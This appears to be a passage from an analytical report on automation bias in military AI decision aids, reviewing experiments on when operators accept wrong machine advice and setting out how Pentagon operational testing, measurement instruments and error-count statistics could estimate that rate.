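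The advice was wrong about half the time under either description. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated judgement, and outside the laboratory it often would be, because systems that have passed serious tests should usually make fewer errors than those that haven't. But the cadets were responding to the description of the adviser, which can stay the same when the adviser gets worse. For example, enemy jamming of a radar could make a system less accurate, but its crew would still know it as a system that had passed its tests.

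The effect was much weaker in civilians. Among the full 9,000, the same claim raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points for AI advice, and it made almost no difference among the 702 young people in the comparison group. General trust in AI seems to matter, since Horowitz and Kahn found that the claim had a substantial effect on people with above-average trust in AI and a smaller effect on the rest. Soldiers may also have learned to take official test results seriously. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports a survey in which US service members' stated trust in AI-enhanced weapons depended partly on regulatory oversight, though the survey did not measure what they would do with the advice.

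This creates a problem for using a test as a forecast. A crew in an operational test knows the system is still on trial, while a crew that receives it a year later is told that it passed. If the cadets' response applied equally to wrong advice, a crew that accepted 10 per cent of the system's errors during the test might accept 18 or 19 per cent afterwards, with no change to the software. That figure is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't separate the effect on right and wrong advice. Still, passing the test could itself lead crews to accept more wrong advice than they did during the test.

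### Machine advice and human advice

The largest experiment with military participants found more caution towards AI. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI decision-support system for targeting and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), was published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

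In this experiment, aversion to AI meant a preference for human sources. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan to have participants assess target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily if human intelligence officers, and not an AI, had supplied the information. He also reports that more detailed information eliminated this gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

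Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account gives the rate at which participants approved wrong targets. Both compare participants' willingness to approve strikes recommended by humans and by AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that officers approve 85 per cent of the wrong targets from human analysts and 70 per cent of those from an AI. The comparison would show aversion to the AI, even though officers approved most of its wrong targets. "No evidence of automation bias" can therefore mean that officers did not defer to the AI more than to humans, without showing how well they would catch its mistakes.

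A preference for humans counts as algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the algorithm's advice is better than the alternative. An officer who hesitates over an unexplained machine recommendation when many civilians could die may be showing good judgement. The hesitation is useful only if it occurs mainly when the recommended target is wrong.

The same uncertainty applies to the result on explanations. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. A commenter on the Schneier on Security post, who had read the paper, says that the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike. Officers can check such data, but a smaller gap between human and machine sources doesn't show that they became better at telling right targets from wrong ones. They may have become more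 willing to approve both kinds of target.

Shereshevsky calls the work "a single study with clear limitations" and urges caution about its findings. He wants further research on the conditions that raise or lower reliance, which seems more useful than asking whether soldiers in general trust AI too much. The experiment tested how approval varied with the source of a recommendation. It didn't measure routine checking during a campaign, so press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved AI-suggested targets within seconds neither refute its results nor follow from them.

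In another experiment, military participants treated human and machine advice alike. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet used a five-point scale to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant then recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians.

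After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice. Tossell and colleagues warn against assuming that a single AI prompt will have a lasting effect on someone's moral priorities.

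The three months of shared work make this experiment unusual, but it can't show how experience affects error detection, because the dilemma had no correct answer. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked them again.

### When participants can check the advice

The highest rates of deference come from civilians who could not check the AI's advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, some with an enemy symbol and some with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried.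 After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot gave random opinions, which differed from the participant's half the time. In the first experiment, with 135 people in a university laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the disagreements. In the second, with 423 people online, the figure was 67.3 per cent. Participants reversed the decision to fire in 61.9 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 66.7 per cent in the second.

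These reversals made participants much less accurate. In the first experiment, they were right 72.1 per cent of the time before the robot responded, but only 53.8 per cent of the time after it had disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot's appearance had little effect. People reversed 65.1 per cent of the disputed answers even when a plain machine displayed its responses in a text box.

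The reversal rates combine responses to right and wrong advice. For the first experiment, one can separate them roughly by assuming that participants' initial judgements were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed. On that assumption, participants reversed their judgement in about 53 per cent of disagreements when the robot was wrong and about 72 per cent when it was right. For the second experiment, the result of the same calculation conflicts with the paper's analysis, so the assumption probably doesn't hold there.

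The title calls this "overtrust", which is debatable. The participants did not know that the advice was random, and they received no feedback that could have shown it. They rated the robot as intelligent, and those who deferred to it had been only about 50 per cent confident in their own answers. Someone with a vague memory of a picture may be sensible to defer to a machine presented as able to process imagery. Automation bias means following an aid instead of available evidence, but here the symbol had gone and the participants had no evidence left to consult. The experiment does show how much unreliable advice can harm unsure people.

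Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to give people a sense of grave stakes under uncertainty, and say they did not intend it to model the military's procedures for identifying targets. They warned participants that mistakes could kill children, and this was taken seriously to some extent. Participants were less willing to abandon an initial judgement of "ally" than one of "enemy", as one would expect from people reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

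In a 2024 Australian experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, as though through the sight of a remote-controlled gun, and had to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared on screen, carrying a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others. The trainees' orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software, and the rest had none.

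The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes, partly because the briefing had told them that the labels might be wrong. They may be right, but the estimates are imprecise. In one of the four analyses, the estimated benefit of correct labels was 0.44 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

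Some trainees also made poor decisions when they relied on their own eyes. If the statistical model is an ordinary logistic one, its estimates for the sharper version of one set of clips imply that trainees decided correctly in about 93 per cent of cases when the stranger held a rifle, but in only about 29 per cent when he held a camera. That would mean they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many mistakes in those clips, but the analysis found no sign that they did. The paper reports the effect on correct decisions overall, so it doesn't show how often trainees accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice.

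Dobos and colleagues caution against concluding too hastily that such labels have no effect in battle. Their scenarios were simple, and they recommend more complex and stressful simulations in which the right decision is less obvious.

### Why the results point in different directions

The experiments asked different questions, and in some of them participants could check advice that others had to take or leave.

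| Experiment | What it compared | Evidence available for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Answers before and after advice, cadets against civilians | Visible aircraft in the easy tasks |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approval of strikes on AI and human intelligence | More detail in one version |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Answers before and after a robot's opinion | None, only memory |
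| Dobos and colleagues | Decisions with right, wrong and no labels | The person on the video |

People deferred most when they had to rely on memory alone. Cadets who could still see the aircraft rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and trainees watching a video showed no detectable response to labels. The measures differ too much for an exact ranking, but the pattern makes sense. It suggests that an analyst might overrule a wrong label on a clear photograph but accept a wrong claim about a suspect based on thousands of intercepted calls.

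The aids in these experiments were wrong far more often than any that an armed force would knowingly field. About half the advice was wrong in the aircraft experiments, the robot's opinions were random, and the Australian clips included as many wrong labels as right ones. Researchers use such high error rates to produce many errors in a short session, but participants who can see the evidence soon have grounds to discount the aid. Operators of a fielded system that is right nearly all the time would have far less reason to check it, so these experiments may underestimate how often experienced operators would accept its rare mistakes.

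How high stakes affect an operator's response to AI advice depends on the weapon. In a planned strike, rejecting the advice usually means not firing, so fear of killing civilians pushes an officer towards rejection. In air defence, an operator who rejects a correct missile warning may die with the rest of the crew. The Israeli participants' caution over collateral damage might therefore not carry over to a Patriot crew, whose fear could push them to accept the warning. Nobody in any of these experiments faced a real threat or could kill anyone, so the results show at most how people respond to the idea of high stakes.

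Three of the four military experiments used cadets or trainee officers, and the Israeli personnel in the fourth used a replica rather than a system they operated every day. The West Point figure of 8.3 per cent is therefore an uncertain forecast for trained air-defence crews. These crews use an aid that is usually right, know that it passed its tests, and may have no time during an attack to check other evidence. Each of these differences would probably make them accept wrong advice more often. Greater skill and the fear of shooting down a friendly aircraft would probably make them accept it less often, and none of the experiments shows which effect would be larger.

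## How militaries test operators and AI together

The cadets, officers and students in those experiments used aids that researchers had built or scripted for the purpose. An armed force has to test the aid it plans to field, with the people who will use it. It does this in stages that can take years, and operators take part in only some of them.

In a hypothetical example, an army is buying software that examines drone video and labels each vehicle as a missile launcher or something else. A targeting analyst sees the label beside the video and accepts or rejects it. Before fielding the software, the army wants to know how often its analysts will accept a wrong label and how often they will reject a right one.

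### Which rules apply

The Pentagon's rules depend on what the software does and how its developers built it. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to undergo realistic testing and to have controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it doesn't cover software that only advises. The vehicle-labelling aid comes under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets binding procedures for operational testing of AI.

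The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* covers software that learns from examples, as the labelling aid does. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* has much more on how people and machines work together, but its scope excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act".

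| Document | Vehicle-labelling aid | General chatbot | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | No | Yes |
| Manual 5000.101 | Yes | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| AI-enabled systems guidebook | Yes | Partly | Its AI components |
| Autonomous systems guidebook | No | No | Yes |

The chatbot has the weakest coverage because the manual excludes generative AI, which writes text or makes images, until test procedures for it mature. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Testers can still examine a chatbot with its users, but have no settled procedure for doing so.

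Older automation follows hand-written rules, and the Department of Defense's AI guidebook treats such software as ordinary, with no special testing challenges. That may be right for the code, but automation bias doesn't depend on whether a rule or a trained model produced the output, and a crew that sees the word "hostile" on a screen can't tell which it was.

Britain's rules are broader. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence, including advisory software as well as weapons. It makes named people responsible for AI risks throughout a system's life, including risks in how people use it. Like the American documents, it sets duties but does not limit the share of wrong recommendations that operators may accept.

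### Tests on stored data

Engineers begin by running the software on recorded video that experts have already labelled. No analyst takes part.

Suppose the recordings show 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers. The software labels 90 vehicles as launchers, and 80 of those labels are correct. Its *precision*, the share of its launcher labels that are correct, is about 89 per cent. Its *recall*, the share of real launchers that it finds, is 80 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 vehicles that it classifies correctly, is 97 per cent.

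An analyst could accept any of the ten false launcher labels, which would be a commission error, or overlook any of the 20 launchers the AI missed, which would be an omission error. This breakdown gives testers a reason to study omission errors more closely, which the accuracy figure alone would not. But the result can't show how many of the 30 mistakes an analyst would catch.

Testers also have to stop developers from tuning the software to the test. Under the manual, developers train a model on one set of data and adjust it on another. They share a third set with the testers so both can measure the finished model the same way. The testers keep a fourth, independent set to themselves. It must represent real operations, include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs.

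Testers could also use the software's errors on the independent set as the seeded errors in later tests with analysts. An engineer who invents errors may choose obvious ones, such as a bus labelled as a launcher, which would make the analysts look more careful than they are. Errors the software made itself are more likely to resemble those it will make in the field.

Even a large set of tests will cover only a tiny part of what the software could encounter. The Department of Defense estimates in its autonomy guidebook that the possible conditions could easily number in the "billions to trillions of combinations". Just 15 features of a scene, such as visibility, snow cover and vehicle colour, with four possible values each, give 4¹⁵ combinations, or more than a billion. Testers therefore have to sample, and the department warns that sampling only ideal conditions will make a system look better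 than it is.

Engineers can often use physical theory to predict how ordinary machinery will behave between the conditions they tested. A trained model, however, may react sharply to a small change in an image, and its developers often can't explain why. The Department of Defense concedes in the AI guidebook that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components", and that these properties make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Analysts' behaviour also varies with their fatigue, their experience and the mistakes they remember.

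### Developmental trials with people

Once the model works reasonably well, the developers have a few users or test staff try it on a screen. They measure whether people understand the display, how long each task takes and where people get stuck. For example, they might find that analysts can't open the video frame behind a label, or read "90 per cent confidence" as a guarantee.

Changes that make checking easier cost least at this stage. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends testing early how well people's trust fits the system and how people and machines work together, to avoid costly rework. The trial can show whether an analyst can check a label, but not whether a busy analyst will do so a year later. The acceptance rates are poor forecasts because the display is still changing. Participants also know that the aid is unfinished, and knowing this made the West Point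 cadets much less willing to take its advice.

Two American organisations have worked on how to test people's reliance on AI. In 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a framework on human systems integration, which means fitting equipment to the people who use it. The framework is one of four parts of the office's guidance, and the others cover the AI model, the system around it and operational testing. The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) at Carnegie Mellon University develops ways to assess whether operators' trust matches what a system can do.

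Calibrated trust, though a sensible aim, doesn't guarantee calibrated reliance. Suppose an analyst correctly believes that the labelling aid is right 90 per cent of the time. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, but if she therefore accepts every label, her wrong-advice acceptance rate is 100 per cent. To do better, she needs to know which labels are doubtful, so a tester has to score her decisions case by case.

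The tests that designers choose can also leave out omission errors, in which an operator misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. For machines that act under human supervision, the Department of Defense recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds well to the alert. An operator could pass every such test and still be unable to respond when the machine fails to detect a problem. Testing for omission errors requires staging problems for which the machine gives no alert.

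### Simulator trials

A simulator lets testers control the machine's mistakes without endangering anyone. The Pentagon classifies its simulations as "live, virtual and constructive". In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual one, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive one, the computer simulates the people too. Only live and virtual simulations can show how much operators rely on AI, because in a constructive one the programmer decides how many wrong labels a simulated analyst accepts.

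For the labelling aid, a virtual trial might have 20 analysts judge 100 vehicles each, with ten wrong labels among each analyst's hundred.

| All analysts together | Accepted | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 right labels | 1,710 | 90 | 5% right-advice rejection |
| 200 wrong labels | 60 | 140 | 30% wrong-advice acceptance |

Both rates are easiest to measure at this stage. The testers know which labels are wrong because they planted them, and they can show every analyst the same errors. They can also repeat the trial with a tighter deadline or a competing radio task to see which rate changes.

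The trial is less realistic than live use because, as in the laboratory, machine errors are frequent and there is no real danger. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense acknowledges that methods for assessing human-machine teams assume "predictable and generalizable human responses", and that this assumption may fail in dynamic or stressful environments. The department thus comes close to admitting that the results may not carry over to combat.

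Testers could examine the problem directly by comparing operators' behaviour in the simulator with their behaviour elsewhere, but the rules don't require or encourage this. The manual requires testers to validate their simulations, particularly how faithfully they represent the system's performance and its environment. A simulator that perfectly reproduces the drone, the weather and the software could therefore be approved without anyone checking whether analysts accept wrong labels in it as often as they do at work.

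### Operational testing

For the operational test, the army uses a version of the aid close to the one it will field. Each American service has its own agency to run these tests. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees major programmes, approves their test plans and reports the results to Congress.

The manual gives the agencies a list of things to evaluate when people and AI work together. Three items bear on reliance:

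- whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected limits
- whether there is "confidence between the user and the DoD system"
- whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent bad outcomes

The item on confidence is a poor safeguard as written, because a crew that trusts a bad system would satisfy it. The item on unexpected behaviour comes closest to the wrong-advice acceptance rate but differs from it, because software that is right 97 per cent of the time is behaving as expected when it gets three labels in a hundred wrong. A test agency could freeze the display, watch the analysts notice, and report that they recognise unexpected behaviour, without showing them a plausible wrong label. The manual sets no minimum number of machine errors and no acceptable rate of either kind.

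Suppose the agency has analysts review 300 labels without planting any errors. At an error rate of 3 per cent, about nine labels will be wrong. If the analysts accept two of those, they have accepted 22 per cent of the wrong labels, and accepting one more would raise that to 33 per cent. Nine errors are too few for a useful estimate of how often analysts accept wrong labels, though the same test could estimate the software's accuracy and the analysts' speed reasonably well.

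Operational tests are good at showing how people use a system that works in theory. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a test of the billing functions in the US military's electronic health record, which is not a decision aid. Front-desk staff could register patients but failed to record some of the details needed for billing, and they had not received adequate training for these added duties. A test on stored data would not have found this. However, the testers couldn't collect data on how staff handled new claims, because staff were still working through a backlog from the old system. A test of the labelling aid would have the same weakness if it relied on whatever mistakes the software happened to make during the test.

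The product can also change after the test. DOT&E describes a portable detector that warns troops of chemical weapons and completed an operational test in August 2024. The programme office then altered the hardware and changed the software to improve detection and reduce false alarms. Soldiers tired of false alarms may respond differently once most alarms are real, so any measurement of their reliance from August 2024 would describe their response to the older detector. The office planned a further trial with soldiers to check the changes.

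DOT&E judged the testing adequate for 16 of the 26 systems it assessed in fiscal year 2025, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. These proportions were similar to those of the previous nine years. The reasons for the lower ratings included tested systems that differed from those the services fielded, too little data, and early fielding without any operational test. DOT&E rates each test as a whole, so an "adequate" rating doesn't mean that testers measured operators' reliance on the system.

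### Questionnaires, eye trackers and logs

Testers study operators with several instruments, each measuring a different part of what happens between a label appearing and an analyst accepting it.

Testers use trust questionnaires to find out how operators feel about a system. In a widely used scale published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, people rate 12 statements, including "I am wary of the system", from one to seven. Such scales are cheap to administer and barely interrupt the test. Testers can learn from the answers that a crew dislikes a system enough to avoid it.

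Operators use workload scales to rate how hard the work felt. The best known is NASA's Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. A high score suggests that an analyst may have had little attention to spare for checking, but it doesn't show that she stopped checking. In its list of human-machine measures, however, the manual uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, which a tester could report without asking the operator anything.

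Eye trackers record where operators look and for how long. If an analyst accepts 50 labels but looks at the video before accepting only ten of them, the tester has direct evidence of how often she checked, even if all 50 labels were right. This is very useful when machine errors are rare. But people can look at evidence without taking it in. The 2010 review of complacency and automation bias described operators who looked at the contradicting information and still followed the wrong advice.

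Of these instruments, only logs of accepted and rejected advice yield the two rates. A useful log records the label as the analyst saw it, the software version, the analyst's response and the response time. Someone must then establish what the vehicle was. Without that last step, testers can tell from a log that analysts accepted 95 per cent of labels, but not whether the 5 per cent they rejected were the wrong ones.

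These instruments work best together. A log might show that two analysts accepted the same wrong label, while the eye tracker shows that one never looked at the video and the other studied it for six seconds. Better training in checking might help the first analyst, but the second may need a clearer picture or more practice recognising launchers.

### Do trust scores predict behaviour?

Military testers still rely heavily on surveys. According to DOT&E, these are "often the only means" to evaluate usability and operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook says that assessing human-machine teams takes more than questionnaires about users' opinions. Both positions are reasonable, because testers have to ask operators whether they are frustrated but can observe whether they accept a wrong label from the AI.

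Operators' answers to questions about trust can be a poor guide to how much they will rely on a system. Patton and Wickens pooled earlier experiments in a 2024 review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, and found that the correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it was quite low on average. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose with reliability about twice as fast as people's use of the automation did.

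Suppose the correlation between analysts' trust scores and their acceptance of wrong labels is 0.3. The scores would then account for 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the variation in how often analysts accept wrong labels. A commander who picked the least trusting analysts, expecting them to be the most careful, would often pick the wrong people. The result on reliability suggests that if developers improve the aid and trust scores jump, a tester may also greatly overestimate how much operators' behaviour has changed.

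The same caution applies to the military sample in the cadet experiment, where general trust in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. More specific questions may predict this better, such as Skitka's about handing over responsibility to the aid, but her students answered them only after flying. A test agency could ask its analysts such questions beforehand and compare the answers with their logs.

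Official guidance doesn't yet offer a standard replacement for the questionnaire. The Department of Defense admits that its models and measures for human-machine teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". It says current assessments rely on single-use test cases that don't treat people and machines as partners, and that reaction time and accuracy may not capture human performance well enough. It recommends measuring situational awareness, communication and how clearly people and machines divide their roles. These measures could help explain why a team failed, but they are harder to score than whether an analyst accepted a wrong label.

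### Exercises and the DASH experiments

Exercises include conditions that controlled tests tend to leave out, such as several headquarters, tired staff and an opponent who adapts. An exercise with the labelling aid might show that a commander treats an analyst's "accept" as a full identification when the analyst meant only that the vehicle deserved a closer look. But umpires rarely record which of the software's recommendations were right.

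The US Air Force's 2025 DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments fall between an exercise and a developmental trial. In short sessions near Las Vegas, battle managers (the officers and crew who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight) worked with software teams on tools that suggest courses of action. The Air Force publicised results from the experiments.

| Result | What it measures |
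|---|---|
| DASH-2: recommendations in under ten seconds | Speed |
| DASH-2: 30 times as many options as human-only teams | Quantity of output |
| DASH-3: recommendations up to 90% faster than traditional methods | Speed |
| DASH-3: 97% of the best software's options were viable, against 48% of the humans' | Quality of output |

People took about 19 minutes to produce their solutions in DASH-3, so a 90 per cent saving would cut that to about two. That is a substantial gain if the options are good, and the 97 per cent figure suggests they can be. However, that figure is for the best software tool, while the 48 per cent seems to describe the human teams as a whole. Comparing the best software with the best human team would be fairer and might show a smaller difference.

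None of the figures measures whether battle managers caught the machine's errors. If 97 per cent of the options were viable, 3 per cent were not. Whether people rejected all of those or chose some is important for assessing reliance, but the published figures do not show it. They also do not show how often people rejected a good machine option in favour of a worse one of their own.

Producing more options also creates more work for the person who checks them. If a human team writes ten options and 48 per cent are viable, about five are bad, while software that produces 300 options at 97 per cent viability produces nine bad ones. This comparison combines figures from two different experiments, so it is only an illustration, but it shows how a much lower error rate can still mean more bad options. A battle manager can argue over ten plans with colleagues but cannot examine 300 in two minutes,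 so the software would have to rank them, and the manager would be relying on its ranking as well.

In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, told reporters that the machines produced plans faster and in greater numbers, but that not all the plans were workable and a human would still have to check them. The Air Force could test this human checking in a future round with little extra effort by marking the unworkable plans, recording which of them the battle managers chose, and publishing the share chosen alongside the speed results.

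### Who is left to run and check the tests

American policy now puts more weight on speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment (an AI's failure to behave as its users intend). One argument for speed is that an old model may make more errors than its replacement. But 30 days leaves little time for a trial with real operators, and a unit that receives a new model every few months may never use one version long enough for the trial's results to apply. These models are also mostly generative, and the operational test manual does not cover generative AI.

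The office that oversees operational testing has meanwhile become much smaller. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

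Sources differ on how many civilians the test office had before the cuts. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, as reporting a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. CBS News put the earlier number of civilian employees at 118. On either count, the test office lost about three-quarters of its civilians. Its budget fell by almost 80 per cent.

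The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 to 173, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That works out to about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts and nearly six after. The ratio is crude, because DOT&E merged some entries and limited its role in others, and because the services' own agencies still run the tests. The cuts mainly affect whether an independent reader examines the test plan. For the labelling aid, such a reader might ask why the plan contains no wrong labels.

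*Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026), a June 2026 review of the cuts, also reported that the office's staff feared the services could use a faster acquisition route, the "middle tier", to avoid some operational testing. GAO left Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee such programmes. This matters for AI because software is a natural candidate for fast acquisition, although the staff's concern is not a finding that the services have avoided testing in this way.

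DOT&E plans to study where the reduced test workforce lacks expertise. It already says that testers need more skill in software integration and data analysis to test AI. It doesn't mention specialists in human behaviour in that context, although it calls for properly designed surveys elsewhere in the report. Skilled data analysts could measure the labelling aid's precision accurately without thinking to test what happens when a label is wrong.

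Outsiders will also find it harder to compare tests with later experience. In summer 2026, the Pentagon restricted access to the test office's annual reports, including old ones that had been public for years, to holders of a defence identity card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics quoted there see an effort to reduce oversight. The official's worry has some basis, since the reports list real deficiencies. But independent researchers need test results to check whether a test predicted behaviour in the field, and these reports were one of the few public places to find them.

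A non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 asks states to train personnel to mitigate automation bias, but it sets no test of whether the training works. The review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is due in November 2026, so as of early October it had produced no agreed text on automation bias. The parties' talks concern autonomous weapons, so a rule adopted there might not cover an aid that only labels vehicles for an analyst.

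## How many machine errors a test needs

The Pentagon's operational test manual sets no minimum number of machine errors for a test, so each test agency has to choose its own. The right number depends on how precisely the army needs to know the rate at which its analysts accept wrong advice. The vehicle-labelling aid is again the example, and all its figures are invented.

Let *e* be the aid's error rate and *a* the wrong-advice acceptance rate (the *W* of the earlier accuracy formula). Then

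accepted errors per recommendation = *e* × *a*.

If the aid gets 5 per cent of its labels wrong (*e*) and analysts accept 20 per cent of those (*a*), then 1 per cent of all labels are wrong and accepted. Engineers can estimate *e* with little effort by running the software on stored video. To estimate *a*, testers need analysts, and only the wrong labels that the analysts see count towards the estimate.

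### What 20 errors can show

Suppose the analysts judge 400 labels, of which 20 are wrong, and accept four of the 20. The estimate of *a* is then 20 per cent. Because the test included only 20 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that would fit the result, is wide, from about 6 to 44 per cent. Over 10,000 labels with the same share wrong, that is between about 30 and 220 accepted errors.

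The same test measures the right-advice rejection rate much more precisely, because the other 380 labels are correct. If analysts reject 19 of them, the estimate is 5 per cent, with an interval of about 3 to 8 per cent. Readers can't see this difference in precision if a test report gives the two rates without intervals.

Now suppose the analysts reject all 20 wrong labels. That is a perfect score, but a crew that sometimes accepts errors could also get it by luck. If analysts accept each wrong label with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance that they reject all *n* of them is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *a* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

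(1 − *a*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *a*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *a* is small, ln(1 − *a*) is close to −*a*, so

*a* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 wrong labels it gives 15 per cent, and an exact calculation gives about 14. A crew with a perfect score on this test could still be accepting one error in seven.

| Wrong labels, all rejected | Upper bound on *a* | Labels needed at *e* = 5% |
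|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 400 |
| 60 | 5% | 1,200 |
| 150 | 2% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 6,000 |

Even the last row holds only if the analysts accept none of the 300 wrong labels. If they accept one, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the test would need about 470 wrong labels to bring it back to 1 per cent.

More accurate software needs a longer test. If the aid errs on only 1 per cent of its labels, testers need 30,000 labels to collect 300 wrong ones. At one label a minute, that takes 500 hours of analysts' time.

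Not every aid needs a bound of 1 per cent. A commander can work out the bound from how many accepted errors the mission can tolerate. If the limit is one in every 1,000 labels and *e* is 5 per cent, *a* can be at most 2 per cent. A test with 150 wrong labels would then be enough if analysts reject them all. But if jamming could double *e* in war, *a* has to be half as large and the test needs 300 wrong labels.

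### Why 300 errors may count as 77

The rule of three assumes that each wrong label is an independent piece of evidence. In practice, a few analysts will each judge many wrong labels, and a careless analyst may accept far more than a careful one. Ten analysts who each see 30 wrong labels therefore provide less information than 300 analysts who each see one.

The *within-operator correlation*, ρ, measures how alike one person's responses are. It is 0 if analysts don't differ in how readily they accept errors, and 1 if each analyst accepts either every error or none. With *k* analysts who see *m* wrong labels each,

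effective number of cases = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

For ten analysts, 30 wrong labels each and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 300 / 3.9, or about 77. If the analysts reject all 300 wrong labels, the upper bound on *a* is about 4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the 300 responses were independent.

| Analysts | Wrong labels each | Total | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
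| 10 | 30 | 300 | 77 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 214 |

Having each analyst label more cases soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.1, ten analysts can never give more information than 100 independent cases would, however many they label. Recruiting more analysts helps much more, although trained analysts may be the hardest thing for a test agency to find. The 0.1 is a guess, and testers would have to replace it with an estimate from earlier trials.

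Results can also cluster by label. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which people searched the same images twice. In one set of images, they missed the same target both times in 12.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 6.8 per cent expected by chance, because some targets are hard to find. If testers show all ten analysts the same 30 wrong labels, the results cover only ten people and 30 errors, and a different 30 errors might give a different result.

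### Seeded errors and rare targets

Seeding seems to solve the problem of getting enough errors. If testers make half the labels wrong, they can collect 300 errors from 600 labels instead of 6,000.

However, errors as frequent as those in the West Point experiment give analysts good reason to distrust the aid and check it more. Research on visual search also suggests that behaviour in such a test will differ from behaviour in live use, because people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear (the *low-prevalence effect*).

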